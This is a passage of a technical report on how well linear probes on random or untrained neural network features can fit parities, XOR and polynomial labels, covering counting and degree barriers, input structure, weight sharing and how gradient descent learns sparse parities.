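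For uniform inputs, a simpler argument explains the square root. Among 100 fair bits, the number of −1s lies between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time. The parity of all 100 bits flips each time this number goes up by one, so a polynomial in the count that changes sign at each of the 20 steps in that range can match the parity on all those inputs. Degree 20 is enough, and a polynomial of that degree is a linear readout of products of up to 20 bits. Its sign predicts the parity with at least 96% accuracy, yet its R-squared is 0. There are about 7 × 10²⁰ such products, more than any network could hold, but still far fewer than the roughly 10³⁰ parities.

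Bindua and colleagues also prove that most large sign tables need nearly as many features as they have rows, even when errors are allowed. But nobody has proved a comparable bound, one that grows as a power of the table's size, for any explicit table.

### The circuit barrier

Kamath and colleagues explain why good lower bounds for accuracy are hard to prove. A depth-two threshold circuit is a neural network with one hidden layer, a single output neuron and unrestricted weights, whose neurons output 0 or 1. *Probabilistic Rank and Matrix Rigidity* (Alman and Williams, 2016) shows that the tables of signs such circuits compute have low rank in an approximate, randomised sense. So if a small circuit of this kind can compute h(x) from descriptions of h and x, a modest number of random features can classify every function h in the class with few errors.

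Proving that an explicit class needs more than polynomially many features at some fixed accuracy would show that no polynomial-size depth-two threshold circuit computes a certain explicit function. As of 2020, complexity theorists did not know how to prove this.

In November 2026, proving a super-polynomial lower bound for depth-two threshold circuits with unrestricted weights was still a major open problem, according to *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026). The best bound it reports grows like n^2.5, up to logarithmic factors. *Kronecker Powers, Orthogonal Vectors, and the Asymptotic Spectrum* (2025) describes the same gap for a closely related type of circuit as decades old.

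However, the fact that a problem is famous and unsolved is weaker evidence of its difficulty than it was in 2020. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 25 November 2026) discusses AI proofs of two lower bounds in neighbouring areas. One separates VP from VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP. The other shows that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, when many experts had expected 2.

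The barrier applies only to statements about every feature map. A theorem that one particular random network can't classify parities accurately would not have the same consequence for circuits, because a different feature map might still succeed. Researchers can also measure a probe's accuracy on an untrained network without any theorem.

### Readouts with limited weights

Limiting the size of the readout weights gives a bound that works for classification losses. If the activations are scaled so that the activation vector φ(x) has length at most 1 on every input, and the weight vector has length at most R, then the average of the label times the output is at most R times the length of v_S, the vector of correlations between the parity χ_S and the activations.

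By Bessel's inequality, the squared lengths of the vectors v_S sum to at most 1 over all parities. The average length over M parities is therefore at most 1/√M, and the average agreement between label and output is at most R/√M. For four-bit parities this is R/1,980. The bound doesn't depend on the width N, so it also holds for infinitely many features, and thus for kernel methods.

Logistic regression has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, at zero weights, and its loss can fall by at most half the agreement. To halve the loss on the average four-bit parity, R has to be at least about 1,370. If a layer has 4,096 activations of typical size 1, the activation vector has length 64, so the weight vector on the raw activations needs a length of at least about 21. A strong weight penalty would prevent weights this large, but logistic regression without a penalty could reach them.

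Kamath and colleagues attribute a similar result to Balcan, Blum and Srebro, who proved in 2008 that a low hinge loss (the loss that support vector machines minimise) requires weights of the order of the square root of the statistical-query dimension. Kamath and colleagues left open whether a low hinge loss also requires many features when the weights are unrestricted.

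## What random ReLU networks can and cannot fit

The counting bound is an upper limit. It doesn't determine how close a random layer comes to that limit or which functions the layer fits first, but both are known fairly exactly for random ReLU neurons on evenly spread inputs. The readout recovers the low-degree polynomial part of the target and misses the rest, and each additional degree takes roughly d times as many neurons, where d is the input dimension.

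### The degree barrier

Ghorbani and colleagues take inputs spread uniformly over a sphere of radius √d and neurons whose weight vectors are random directions of length 1. They study the smallest squared error that any linear readout can reach, as if the training data were unlimited. If the width N lies between d^k and d^(k+1), and not too close to either end, then for large d, with probability close to 1,

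smallest error ≈ variance of the part of the target with degree above k

So the readout fits all of the target function's part up to degree k, and none of the rest. This holds for each target separately, whereas the classical theorems only bound the worst case over a large class of functions.

The theorem's negative half needs almost no assumptions about the activation function, but its positive half requires the activation to have some variance at every degree up to k, which the plain ReLU lacks. Since max(0, z) is a linear function plus an even one, a layer of ReLU neurons without biases has an R-squared of 0 for x₁x₂x₃ at any width. Adding a bias, as in max(0, z − 0.5), fixes this.

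The tangent model, with its d features per neuron instead of one, gains one degree. The theorem also gives the error when the target is itself a single ReLU neuron with a weight vector of length 1 and no bias:

| Width N | Random features fit up to degree | Variance missed | Tangent model fits up to degree | Variance missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d to d² | 1 | 27% | 2 | 3.3% |
| d² to d³ | 2 | 3.3% | 3 | 3.3% |
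| d³ to d⁴ | 3 | 3.3% | 4 | 1.4% |
| d⁴ to d⁵ | 4 | 1.4% | 5 | 1.4% |

The advantage of the tangent model disappears if we count fitted coefficients instead of neurons. With p coefficients, both models fit polynomials of the same degree, although the tangent model takes about d times less computation to evaluate. On a typical target, neither does better than a linear regression on the products of up to k inputs.

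### Why each degree takes so many more neurons

All the weight vectors have the same length, so the share of variance at each degree is the same for every neuron. With 100 inputs, there are about 5,000 uncorrelated functions of degree 2. A neuron with a random weight direction spreads its quadratic part thinly over all of them, and the readout has to combine these small contributions to fit its target.

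A random ReLU network can approximate the target x₁x₂ if each neuron's readout coefficient is w₁w₂, the product of its first two weights. A neuron's even part, ½|w·x|, tends to be larger when w₁x₁ and w₂x₂ have the same sign. The weighted sum of the neurons' outputs is therefore proportional to x₁x₂ on average over random directions. The rest of each neuron's output averages out, leaving noise that shrinks like 1/√N for N neurons. With d inputs, the resulting R-squared is about 1/(1 + 2.1d²/N). For 100 inputs, this is 0.16 at 4,096 neurons, 0.5 at about 21,000 and 0.9 at about 190,000.

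A fitted readout does better because it can also cancel the constant and linear parts of the neurons, but symmetry limits its expected R-squared. The argument for parities also works on the sphere, with rotations in place of renamed coordinates. All functions of pure degree k therefore have the same expected R-squared, at most the number of neurons N divided by the number of uncorrelated functions of that degree. For 4,096 neurons and 100 inputs, the limits are nearly the same as those for parities.

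*Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021) gives a version of this argument that does not depend on the sphere. The paper splits the space of functions into uncorrelated pieces, each with an eigenvalue equal to the average squared correlation between that piece and a random neuron. Ridge regression on random features fits the pieces in order of decreasing eigenvalue. It fits a piece with eigenvalue λ² once N is well above the sum of all smaller eigenvalues divided by λ². On the sphere, all pieces of degree k have the same eigenvalue, of order 1/d^k, which produces the steps. Uniform bits behave the same way, with parities as the pieces. Unevenly spread inputs can have quite different eigenvalues, which can lower the barrier.

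The boundary d^k is only a rough guide at realistic sizes. *Denoising Is Stein* (2026) works out the constant for odd degrees in the setting of diffusion models, which generate data by learning to remove noise. Its targets depend on a hidden direction, and features chosen without knowledge of that direction resolve the degree-k part of the target once there are about d^k/k! of them. For cubic functions of 100 inputs, that is about 167,000 features instead of a million. The threshold cannot be raised, because a suitable set of that many polynomials is enough.

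Yehudai and Shamir prove that, for any distribution of inputs of length at most 1, gradient descent on a wide one-hidden-layer network does about as well as the best degree-k polynomial with bounded coefficients, provided the activation has the right terms in its Taylor series. Training hardly moves the inner weights, so the network does at least as well as random features, and every such polynomial is an average of random features with suitable coefficients. The required width is polynomial in the input dimension d for fixed k, but the exponent is very large. For quadratic polynomials of 100 inputs, the guarantee needs more than 10¹⁴⁷ neurons. The theorem therefore shows what is possible in principle, but Ghorbani and colleagues' result is a better guide to actual widths.

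### Simulations with quadratic and cubic targets

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the theory on a quadratic target, the sum of the squares of the first half of the input coordinates minus the sum of the squares of the second half. They used ReLU neurons with a shift of 0.5, fitted the readout by least squares, and measured the error on 1,500 new test points, averaging over ten runs. With 20, 30, 50 and 100 input coordinates, random features never beat a constant prediction. The tangent model learned the quadratic target, with an error that seemed to approach zero as the training data grew. It failed on a cubic target, the sum of xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ over all coordinates, with 30 and 50 coordinates.

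They then drew the weight vectors along the coordinate axes, with random lengths, and again fitted only the readout. The error on the cubic target fell well below that of a constant prediction. So a network of this size can represent the target, and the random features failed because their directions were unrelated to it.

*Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (Ghorbani, Mei et al., 2019) calculates exact errors for quadratic targets on Gaussian inputs when the width is proportional to the input dimension d. By its formulas, if the target is the sum of the squares of half the input coordinates and the models have d/2 neurons with the activation z², random features leave 83% of the variance unexplained, the tangent model leaves 37.5%, and a network with trained inner weights leaves none. The trained network finds the directions that matter most to the target, while the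 tangent model fits the target only along its initial random directions.

Even with many more neurons, random features in this example would miss half the variance as long as the number of neurons stayed proportional to d. The half they explain comes from the squared length of the input, the only quadratic function that rotations leave unchanged. A probe can read the squared length from a random layer quite easily. It is constant on a sphere, so it plays no part in the earlier theorem.

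### The same steps in the number of examples

So far the readout has had unlimited data. With n training examples and a very wide random layer, ridge regression turns into a kernel method, whose prediction has the form

f(x) = a₁h(x₁·x) + a₂h(x₂·x) + … + aₙh(xₙ·x)

where x₁, …, xₙ are the training inputs and h is a fixed function. This is a random-feature model with n neurons whose weight vectors are the training inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues use this observation to carry their theorem over directly, with n in place of N. If n lies between d^k and d^(k+1), no such method can fit more than the degree-k part of the target.

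The result applies to every kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs, including the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide, fully connected network of any depth. Under lazy training, such a network can't beat a constant prediction on x₁³ − 3x₁ until the number of examples is close to d³, even though this target depends on only one input coordinate.

Mei and colleagues show that when width and sample size are both finite, the smaller of the two determines the degree of polynomial the model can fit. Widening a random layer far beyond the number of examples therefore brings no improvement, and a probe on an untrained network can fail for lack of examples even if the layer has enough neurons to fit the label. *A Geometrical Analysis of Kernel Ridge Regression and its Applications* (Gavrilopoulos, Lecué and Shang, 2024) extends the stepwise dependence on sample size to polynomial kernels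 on inputs that need not come from a sphere, as long as extreme values are about as rare as under a Gaussian distribution.

### A single steep neuron

Yehudai and Shamir use a target that is itself one neuron, max(0, w*·x + b*), with standard Gaussian inputs. Their features have the form f(Wx), where the rows of W are random directions of length 1 and f can be almost any function that is not exponentially large. This includes the neurons of a fully connected random network at any depth. They prove that there is a bias b*, of size at most 6d⁴ + 1, such that for every w* of length d³ the following holds with probability exponentially close to 1. If a readout with coefficients u₁, …, u_N has a squared error of at most 1/50, then

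N × (largest |uᵢ|) ≥ e^(cd) / (200d⁴)

for some constant c > 0. The readout needs exponentially many features or exponentially large coefficients. The proof goes through a different target, a wave, and then returns to the neuron:

1. Adding 6d² + 1 ReLU neurons that have the same weight vector and evenly spaced biases gives a zigzag function ψ that runs back and forth between −1 and +1. If w has length d, the projection w·x has a standard deviation of d, so it typically ranges over many periods of the zigzag. The mean square of ψ(w·x) is at least 1/6.
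2. Waves in different directions are almost uncorrelated. For cosines, the average of cos(u·x)·cos(v·x) is e^(−d²) when u and v are perpendicular and have length d. Most random directions are close to perpendicular, and the exceptions are exponentially rare. A fixed function can't correlate with many functions that are uncorrelated with each other, so its average squared correlation with ψ(w·x), over random directions w, is exponentially small in d.
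3. The correlation between a readout and the wave is then at most N × (largest |uᵢ|) times an exponentially small number. The squared error is at least 1/6 minus twice that correlation, so a good fit to the wave requires N × (largest |uᵢ|) to be exponentially large.
4. If the features could fit each of the 6d² + 1 neurons cheaply, adding up those fits would give a cheap fit to the wave. So at least one of the biases must give a hard neuron. The addition can magnify the error by a factor of about 12d², which means that the argument only rules out fits accurate to about 1/d². Multiplying the neuron by d² turns this into a constant error and increases the length of its weight vector from d to d³.
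5. Gaussian inputs and the rows of W both look the same after any rotation. If one direction w* is hard, every direction of the same length is equally hard.

The last step depends on a random, rotationally symmetric first layer. Yehudai and Shamir also prove a theorem without this assumption, which covers convolutional networks, tangent features and kernel functions centred on training examples. But it only shows that some direction w* is hard, and which one may depend on how the features are drawn. Without the symmetry assumption, a theorem about every direction would be false, because features can be built by hand to fit any given direction, just as they can for a given parity.

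The condition on the coefficients comes from step 3, which adds up correlations feature by feature. Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that it was unnecessary, and Kamath and colleagues proved the conjecture. They draw exponentially many random directions and show that, with probability at least ½, all the resulting waves are nearly uncorrelated. Their generalised counting bound then requires exponentially many features, whatever the coefficients. A shorter proof for the wave itself replaces the N features with uncorrelated functions that span the same space, applies step 2 to each, and adds up the results. The average R-squared over directions is then at most 120·N·e^(−cd).

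### How much of the difficulty is steepness

The theorem depends heavily on the weight vector having length d³. A ReLU neuron with a long weight vector is one with a short weight vector multiplied by a constant, because max(0, d³z) = d³·max(0, z). The hard neuron's values are therefore huge, which makes a squared error of 1/50 a very strict requirement. With 100 inputs and a bias near zero, it means an R-squared within about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ of 1. A random layer that fits all quadratic functions already explains 97% of this neuron's variance. Yehudai and Shamir describe this trade-off between weight length and error. For a weight vector of length 1, their argument only covers errors below 1/(50d³), or 2 × 10⁻⁸ with 100 inputs.

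So the theorem does not show that probes on random features score badly when the label is an ordinary ReLU neuron. The wave from the proof is a much better candidate for a label that such probes fit badly. Its values stay between −1 and +1 over the range that matters, its slope is d almost everywhere, and probes on any random layer of practical width fit it with an R-squared close to zero.

*On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs* (Hsu, Sanford and colleagues, 2021) bounds the number of random ReLU features needed to fit functions with slope at most L to root-mean-square error ε, when inputs are uniform on the cube [−1, 1]^d. If L/ε stays constant as d grows, this number is polynomial in d, with an exponent proportional to (L/ε)². If (L/ε)² grows in proportion to d, the number is exponential in d. The upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor in the exponent,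 and neither restricts the readout's coefficients. This is consistent with the degree barrier, because on Gaussian inputs a function with variance 1 and typical slope L has an average degree of about L².

The lower bound applies the counting argument to sine waves √2·sin(πK·x), where K is a vector of integers. With 100 inputs, there are about 31 million uncorrelated waves for which K has four entries of ±1 and zeros elsewhere, and none has a slope above 8.9. The distribution of the random weights stays the same when coordinates are swapped or signs are flipped, so each wave has the same expected R-squared. For √2·sin(π(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)), a random layer of 4,096 neurons has an expected R-squared of at most 0.00013. This target is bounded, only moderately steep, and depends on a single projection of the input.

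### What depth changes

Adding more random layers does not remove the limit from rotational symmetry, because that limit, like the one for parities, depends only on the first layer's weights. The theorem about a single steep neuron also covers random networks of any depth.

Depth changes how a neuron's variance is spread over the degrees. Neurons in a second ReLU layer have a degree-3 part even when no neuron has a bias, because applying a ReLU to a sum of linear and even functions gives a function that is not itself a sum of linear and even functions. A wide enough two-layer network can therefore fit some targets that a one-layer network without biases cannot fit at any width.

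Depth can also help a classifier that only needs to get the sign right. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes*, prove that two random ReLU layers with biases make two classes linearly separable with high probability if each class consists of finitely many convex pieces, the pieces meet a geometric condition, and the layers are wide enough. The required widths grow at most linearly with the dimension that the pieces span, but exponentially with other quantities, such as how close the classes are relative to their distance from the origin.

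Their paper also gives a classification problem that no ReLU network with one hidden layer of finite width can solve, whether trained or random. The inputs are points in three dimensions whose coordinates all have absolute value at least 1, and the class is the sign of x₁x₂x₃, which is the parity of the three signs. A suitable network with two hidden layers separates the two classes. The impossibility depends on the inputs being unbounded, since one hidden layer is enough for bounded classes that are some distance apart.

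The theorem about random layers does not cover this example, because its geometric condition fails when pieces of opposite classes extend to infinity in the same direction, as neighbouring regions do here. Liu and Yang show that random networks of every finite depth and width fail with probability 1 on a problem with three horizontal strips in the plane that extend infinitely to the right, where the middle strip is one class and the outer two are the other. A random neuron's boundary is almost never exactly horizontal, so far enough to the right, each neuron is either on across all three strips or off across all three. The network is therefore linear there, and no linear function separates the middle strip from both of its neighbours.

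On bounded inputs the geometric condition always holds, so the theorem guarantees that random layers can separate the two classes of a parity of k signs. But the exponent in the required width grows with the number of convex pieces in a class, which is 2^(k−1) if each sign pattern is one piece.

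## When inputs, architecture or initial weights make a hard function easy

The limits so far assume evenly spread inputs, a fully connected first layer, and random weights that favour no direction. Changing any one of these can make a hard function easy, so premise (A) has to hold for the inputs, architecture and initial weights used in the probing experiment.

### Inputs that vary mostly in a few directions

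Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, give d₀ of the d input directions a variance of r² and the rest a variance of 1. The target depends only on the d₀ strong directions. In this spiked-covariate model, the degree barrier still holds, but with d replaced by an effective dimension:

d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²)

Fitting the target's degree-k part therefore takes a width of about d_eff^k. Their simulations used 1,024 inputs with 16 strong directions, for which the formula gives these rough widths:

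| Variance r² | d_eff | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1 million | 1.1 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| 8 | 128 | 16,384 | 2.1 million | 268 million |
| 64 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 | 65,536 |

At r² = 64, the 16 strong directions carry half of the total variance.

This happens because a single neuron's random weights are about equally large in every direction, so one input direction contributes to w·x in proportion to its share of the total variance, which is 1/1,024 at r² = 1 and about 1/32 at r² = 64. The squared correlation between the neuron and a product of k strong directions scales like the k-th power of that share, and the required width scales like the inverse of the squared correlation. The formula for d_eff uses only the larger of d₀ and d/r², while the exact inverse share is close to their sum, so the last row of the table is too low by a factor of about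 2 per degree.

In simulations by Ghorbani and colleagues, the target was a polynomial of degree 4 with no linear part. The error of random features fell steeply as r² rose, and the curves for different r² nearly coincided when plotted against log N / log d_eff. A trained network had lower error throughout and depended much less on r².

They also tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Smooth, large-scale patterns contain most of the variance in these pictures and most of the information about the label. On the original pictures, 321,126 random features were about as accurate as a trained network with 4,096 neurons. As they added noise to the fine detail, which spreads the variance more evenly, the accuracy of the random features fell much faster than the network's.

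High-variance input directions help random features only if the label depends on them. Demir and Doğan (2024), in *Input-Label Correlation Governs a Linear-to-Nonlinear Transition in Random Features…*, study random features when the width and the number of examples are proportional to the input dimension. When the inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, random features do no better than a linear model with added noise. They can do better when one direction has much higher variance and is sufficiently aligned with the direction that determines the label. With 400 input dimensions, 500 features and a variance of 21 in the strong direction, the best polynomial activation had almost the same error as the best linear one up to an alignment (cosine) of 0.3, and clearly lower error above 0.6.

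Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, give a more general formula for kernel methods, which correspond to infinitely wide random layers. Take the principal directions of the inputs, with variances γ₁, γ₂ and so on. For a product of k of these directions, the kernel's eigenvalue is approximately

λ = c_k × (product of the k variances)

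where c_k depends on the kernel and the degree. The kernel fits functions roughly in order of decreasing λ. For a Gaussian kernel of width σ, each extra degree multiplies c_k by 1/σ². If two directions each have a variance of 0.1σ² and a third has 0.001σ², the product of the first two has a relative eigenvalue of 0.01, and the third direction by itself has 0.001. The kernel therefore fits the degree-2 function first.

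The formula predicted the test error of kernel regression on several image datasets from the covariance of the images and a polynomial expansion of the target. It was less accurate for narrow kernels and for simpler datasets, such as handwritten digits and tabular data, whose inputs look less Gaussian. Networks with trained inner weights learned polynomial targets in the same order, in time roughly proportional to 1/√λ.

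By the same reasoning, uneven inputs can make other labels harder. In the example with r² = 64, each weak direction has 1/2,032 of the total variance instead of 1/1,024, so the product of two weak directions needs about four times as many neurons as before.

### Two strong binary features

Suppose two yes-or-no properties a and b, written as +1 or −1, shift the input strongly along two perpendicular directions. The inputs then cluster around the four corners of a square, and computing the XOR of a and b is almost a two-dimensional problem. The neurons max(0, a + b) and max(0, −a − b) add up to |a + b| = 1 + ab, which encodes the XOR. Random weights often point near the useful directions in a plane, unlike in 1,000 dimensions.

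The estimate for x₁x₂ in the previous section extends to this case. If the two properties account for shares s_a and s_b of the total input variance, both small, a random ReLU layer of width N reaches an R-squared of at least about

1 / (1 + 2.1/(N·s_a·s_b))

| Variance share of each property | Width for an R-squared of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.13% (one of 768 equal directions) | 1.2 million |
| 1% | 21,000 |
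| 5% | 840 |

The counting bound still holds here, but products of strong features get the largest part of the total R-squared it allows.

*Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* (2023) points out that real data have a low intrinsic dimension, which theories that assume evenly spread inputs miss. A label that depends on two properties of text or pictures may therefore be much easier than you would expect from the number of input dimensions. But the properties have to be strong in the input to the random weights. In an untrained language model, that input is token embeddings, where a property that depends on a few frequent words can be strong. Whether a sentence is true is probably not strong there, even if truth is one of the strongest directions in the trained model's activations.

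### Unbalanced bits

Parities are uncorrelated only if the bits are fair and independent. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, use the right building blocks for independent bits with unequal odds. If a bit has mean μ, its standardised version is

φᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(1 − μ²)

and products of different φᵢ are uncorrelated. Substituting xᵢ = μ + √(1 − μ²)·φᵢ into a parity and multiplying out gives terms of every degree. For the parity of four bits with the same odds, the variance divides as follows:

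| How often each bit is +1 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 75% | 5% | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| 90% | 45% | 38% | 14% | 2% |

When each of four independent bits is 1 with probability 0.9, a linear readout of the bits has an R-squared of 0.45 on their parity, and adding pairwise products raises it to 0.84. Many properties of text hold for only a small minority of inputs, so biased bits may be more typical than fair ones.

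Cornacchia and colleagues prove that unequal odds usually give functions of a few bits a linear part. If each bit's mean is drawn at random between −η and η, then with high probability every relevant bit has a linear coefficient that does not shrink as the number of inputs grows. In the worst case this coefficient scales like η^(k−1) for k relevant bits, so it can still be small. For any fixed set of odds, some functions remain hard, such as the product of the standardised bits φᵢ, which has no part of lower degree.

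Shifting the mean of Gaussian inputs has a similar effect. The target h₄(w·x) has no linear or quadratic part when the inputs have mean 0. Shifting the inputs by one standard deviation along w puts 8% of the target's variance in a linear part and 35% in a quadratic part.

### Weights shared across positions

In *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) apply the same random weights to all d cyclic shifts of the input and average the results, as a convolutional network with average pooling does. If cyclic shifts of the input leave the target unchanged, these features fit the target's degree-k part at a width of about d^(k−1), instead of the d^k needed with fully connected random features.

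Shift averaging helps because a shift-invariant function must give the same coefficient to a parity and all its shifted copies, which merges up to d parities into one pattern. With 100 bits, the 161,700 three-bit parities merge into 1,617 patterns, and the 3,921,225 four-bit parities into 39,225. The counting bound limits an ordinary layer of 4,096 neurons to an average R-squared of 0.025 on three-bit parities. A shift-averaged layer of the same width has more neurons than there are three-bit patterns, so the bound no longer rules out a good fit. For four bits, shift averaging raises the bound from 0.001 to 0.10.

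The saving applies only to targets that don't change when the input is shifted. For the parity x₁x₂x₃ at one fixed position, shift-averaged features have an R-squared of at most 0.01, however many are used. Mei and colleagues also show that adding shifted copies of the training examples gives an ordinary kernel method the same saving in examples, but averaging a fitted kernel method's predictions over shifts brings no significant gain.

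Their filters cover the whole input, but practical convolutional filters usually cover a few neighbouring positions, which can make local labels very easy. A filter over five bits computes a function of those bits, and every such function is a linear combination of their 32 parities. If the readout can weight each position separately, a modest number of random filters is therefore enough to represent any parity within the window, however long the input is.

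### The parity of all the bits

The counting bound does not show that the parity of all d bits is hard, because there is only one such function. As Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021) point out in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels*, a kernel could have it as its only feature. The degree barrier that Mei and colleagues prove for uniform bits does not show it either, since that barrier holds for a fixed degree as d grows, and this parity has degree d. So how hard the parity is for random features depends on how the random weights are distributed.

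Weights of +1 and −1 make the full parity easy. The expansion of the three-bit majority, rearranged, gives

x₁x₂x₃ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2·Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃)

so a readout of the three bits and one threshold neuron (a neuron that outputs the sign of w·x) computes their parity exactly. With random signs as weights, the neuron computes the majority of the products wᵢxᵢ, and the same formula gives the parity multiplied by the known number w₁w₂w₃. Gaussian weights often work for three bits too. Unless one weight outweighs the other two together, the neuron still computes a majority, which happens about 35% of the time.

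For a larger odd number of bits, one neuron is no longer enough, but an average over many neurons works:

1. The majority of d bits has a coefficient on the full parity of size c = (d−1 choose (d−1)/2) / 2^(d−1), or about √(2/(πd)). The parity flips each time one more bit becomes −1, so most contributions cancel. They don't cancel at the halfway point, because the majority flips there too.
2. Give each neuron random signs as weights, and multiply its output by the product of its own weights. For any fixed input, the average of the result over random weights is exactly ±c times the parity of the input. The lower-degree terms average to zero.
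3. With N neurons, the remaining noise has a size of about 1/√N. The R-squared is therefore about 1/(1 + πd/(2N)).

For 101 bits, c is 0.08, and 4,096 random neurons give an R-squared of 0.96 on a function of degree 101. With 25,000 neurons, the readout has the correct sign on all 2¹⁰¹ inputs with probability at least about 99.99%.

The full parity is in fact exactly as easy for these neurons as a single input bit, because the majority's coefficients are symmetric:

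| Bits in the parity, out of 101 | Size of the correlation with one sign-weight neuron |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.0008 |
| 51 | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 99 | 0.0008 |
| 101 | 0.08 |

*Learning High-Degree Parities* proves the general result for other activation functions. With suitable biases, a linear readout can classify the full parity perfectly from on the order of d⁴ ReLU neurons, or d² neurons whose output stops rising at 5. This works because, when the weights are ±1, w·x gives the number of bits that differ in sign from their weights, and that number determines the parity of x up to a known sign.

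Gaussian weights destroy this relation. Consider a neuron that outputs the wave sin(t·w·x), since an activation function can be built from waves of different frequencies t. For an odd number of bits, its correlation with the full parity is, up to sign,

sin(t·w₁) × sin(t·w₂) × … × sin(t·w_d)

With sign weights and t = π/2, every factor is +1 or −1, so the wave is the parity. With Gaussian weights, the mean square of each factor is below ½ at every frequency, so the wave's root-mean-square correlation with the parity is below 2^(−d/2), which is 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ for 101 bits. *Learning High-Degree Parities* proves a similar exponential bound for ReLU neurons.

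The product of sines also shows that the easy case is fragile. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to the sign weights, the root-mean-square correlation at t = π/2 is 0.54 for 50 bits and 0.09 for 200 bits. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it is about 0.00002 for 50 bits. If a neuron has a weight of zero on any bit, its output does not depend on that bit, so its correlation with the full parity is exactly zero. With weights drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2, no frequency gives a root-mean-square correlation above 0.002 for 50 bits.

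This agrees with the experiments in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, which trained all layers of a ReLU network with three hidden layers on the parity of 50 bits. The network learned the parity when its initial weights were signs. It still learned somewhat with noise of 0.1 or 0.2, but not with larger noise. At higher input dimensions, even noise of 0.1 prevented learning. The network also failed to learn from sparse sign weights or from the four-valued weights.

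Under Gaussian weights, the full parity satisfies premise (A), but it would make a useless probe target, because a useful label must be one that training can learn but random features cannot efficiently represent. The paper proves that noisy gradient descent with a correlation loss, on a two-layer ReLU network of polynomial size with Gaussian initial weights, does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps.

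### Checks before calling a label hard

Before relying on a theorem about random features, an experimenter whose label is built from several properties can check the inputs in two ways. The first is to count how often each combination of properties occurs, because rare combinations move the label's variance to lower-degree terms. The second is to measure how much of the input's variance each property accounts for at the point where the random weights begin. Regressing the label on the raw inputs and on products of their top principal components combines both checks. If that regression fits well, a random layer of moderate width probably will too.

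The untrained network should have the same architecture as the trained one, including any weight sharing, and use the same initialisation code. Some XOR experiments on language models instead shuffle a trained model's weights to make the baseline. Shuffling keeps the distribution of the trained weights, which can differ from the distribution at initialisation.

These checks can show that a label is easy, but they can't prove that it is hard, because real inputs may have useful structure that variances and pairwise products miss. Training a probe on several untrained copies of the model tests the inputs, architecture and initial weights together. If the probe fails, that is evidence of a hard label only if it had enough examples and a well-chosen weight penalty. In Kutluozen and colleagues' experiment, choosing the penalty well was enough to double the untrained score.

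## How gradient training finds a sparse parity

The best-studied labels that training can learn but random features cannot efficiently represent are sparse parities. A sparse parity is the product of k bits out of d, where k is small and the learner does not know which bits matter. Barak and colleagues explained how gradient descent finds the relevant bits, and the same mathematics shows why it fails when k is large.

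### The Fourier gap

Take a single ReLU neuron max(0, w·x) with every weight equal to 1, an odd number d of uniform ±1 inputs, and a parity of an even number k of bits as the label. If the training loss is minus the average of label times output, gradient descent changes the weight on bit i in proportion to

Gᵢ = average of χ_S(x)·xᵢ·A(x)

where A(x) is 1 if the neuron is active, meaning that more than half the bits are +1, and 0 otherwise.

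The product χ_S(x)·xᵢ is a parity. If bit i is relevant, xᵢ cancels and leaves a parity of k−1 bits; otherwise the product is a parity of k+1 bits. Since A = ½(1 + Maj), Gᵢ is half of the majority's coefficient on that parity. The majority has larger coefficients on smaller sets than on slightly larger ones, by a factor of (d−k)/(k−1) here, so the weights on the relevant bits get larger gradients. Barak and colleagues call the difference a Fourier gap. If the gap is γ, any gradient estimate accurate to within γ/2 on each weight has its k largest entries at the relevant bits.

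With five bits and the label x₁x₂, the majority's coefficient is 3/8 on each single bit and −1/8 on each set of three. The push is therefore 3/16 on x₁ and x₂, and −1/16 on the other three bits. Recomputing it after each step, with a step size of 4, gives:

| Step | Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Weights on x₃, x₄ and x₅ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3.75 | −0.25 |

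The push on the weights of x₁ and x₂ grows from 3/16 to 1/4 after the first step, because the neuron now depends more on those two bits. The other weights shrink and then oscillate around zero.

One neuron cannot compute the parity, but its gradient already identifies the two bits. With more inputs and larger k, the signal is much weaker. For 101 bits, the pushes at the start have these sizes:

| k | Relevant bit | Irrelevant bit | Examples needed for the signal to equal the sampling noise |
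|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 300 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 0.00001 | 3 million |
| 6 | 0.00001 | 0.0000007 | 3 billion |

For odd k, this neuron gets no signal because the majority function has no terms with an even number of bits. A large enough bias restores the signal.

### From the gap to a trained network

Barak and colleagues prove this for a two-layer ReLU network with random initial weights of +1 and −1. A neuron is useful if all its weights on the k relevant bits have the same sign, which happens with probability 2^(1−k). In one large first step, weight decay erases the initial weights and leaves only the gradient. The useful neurons then depend almost entirely on the sum of the relevant bits. That sum determines the parity, which a readout of k useful neurons with different biases can compute. After the first step, they train only the readout, which is a convex problem.

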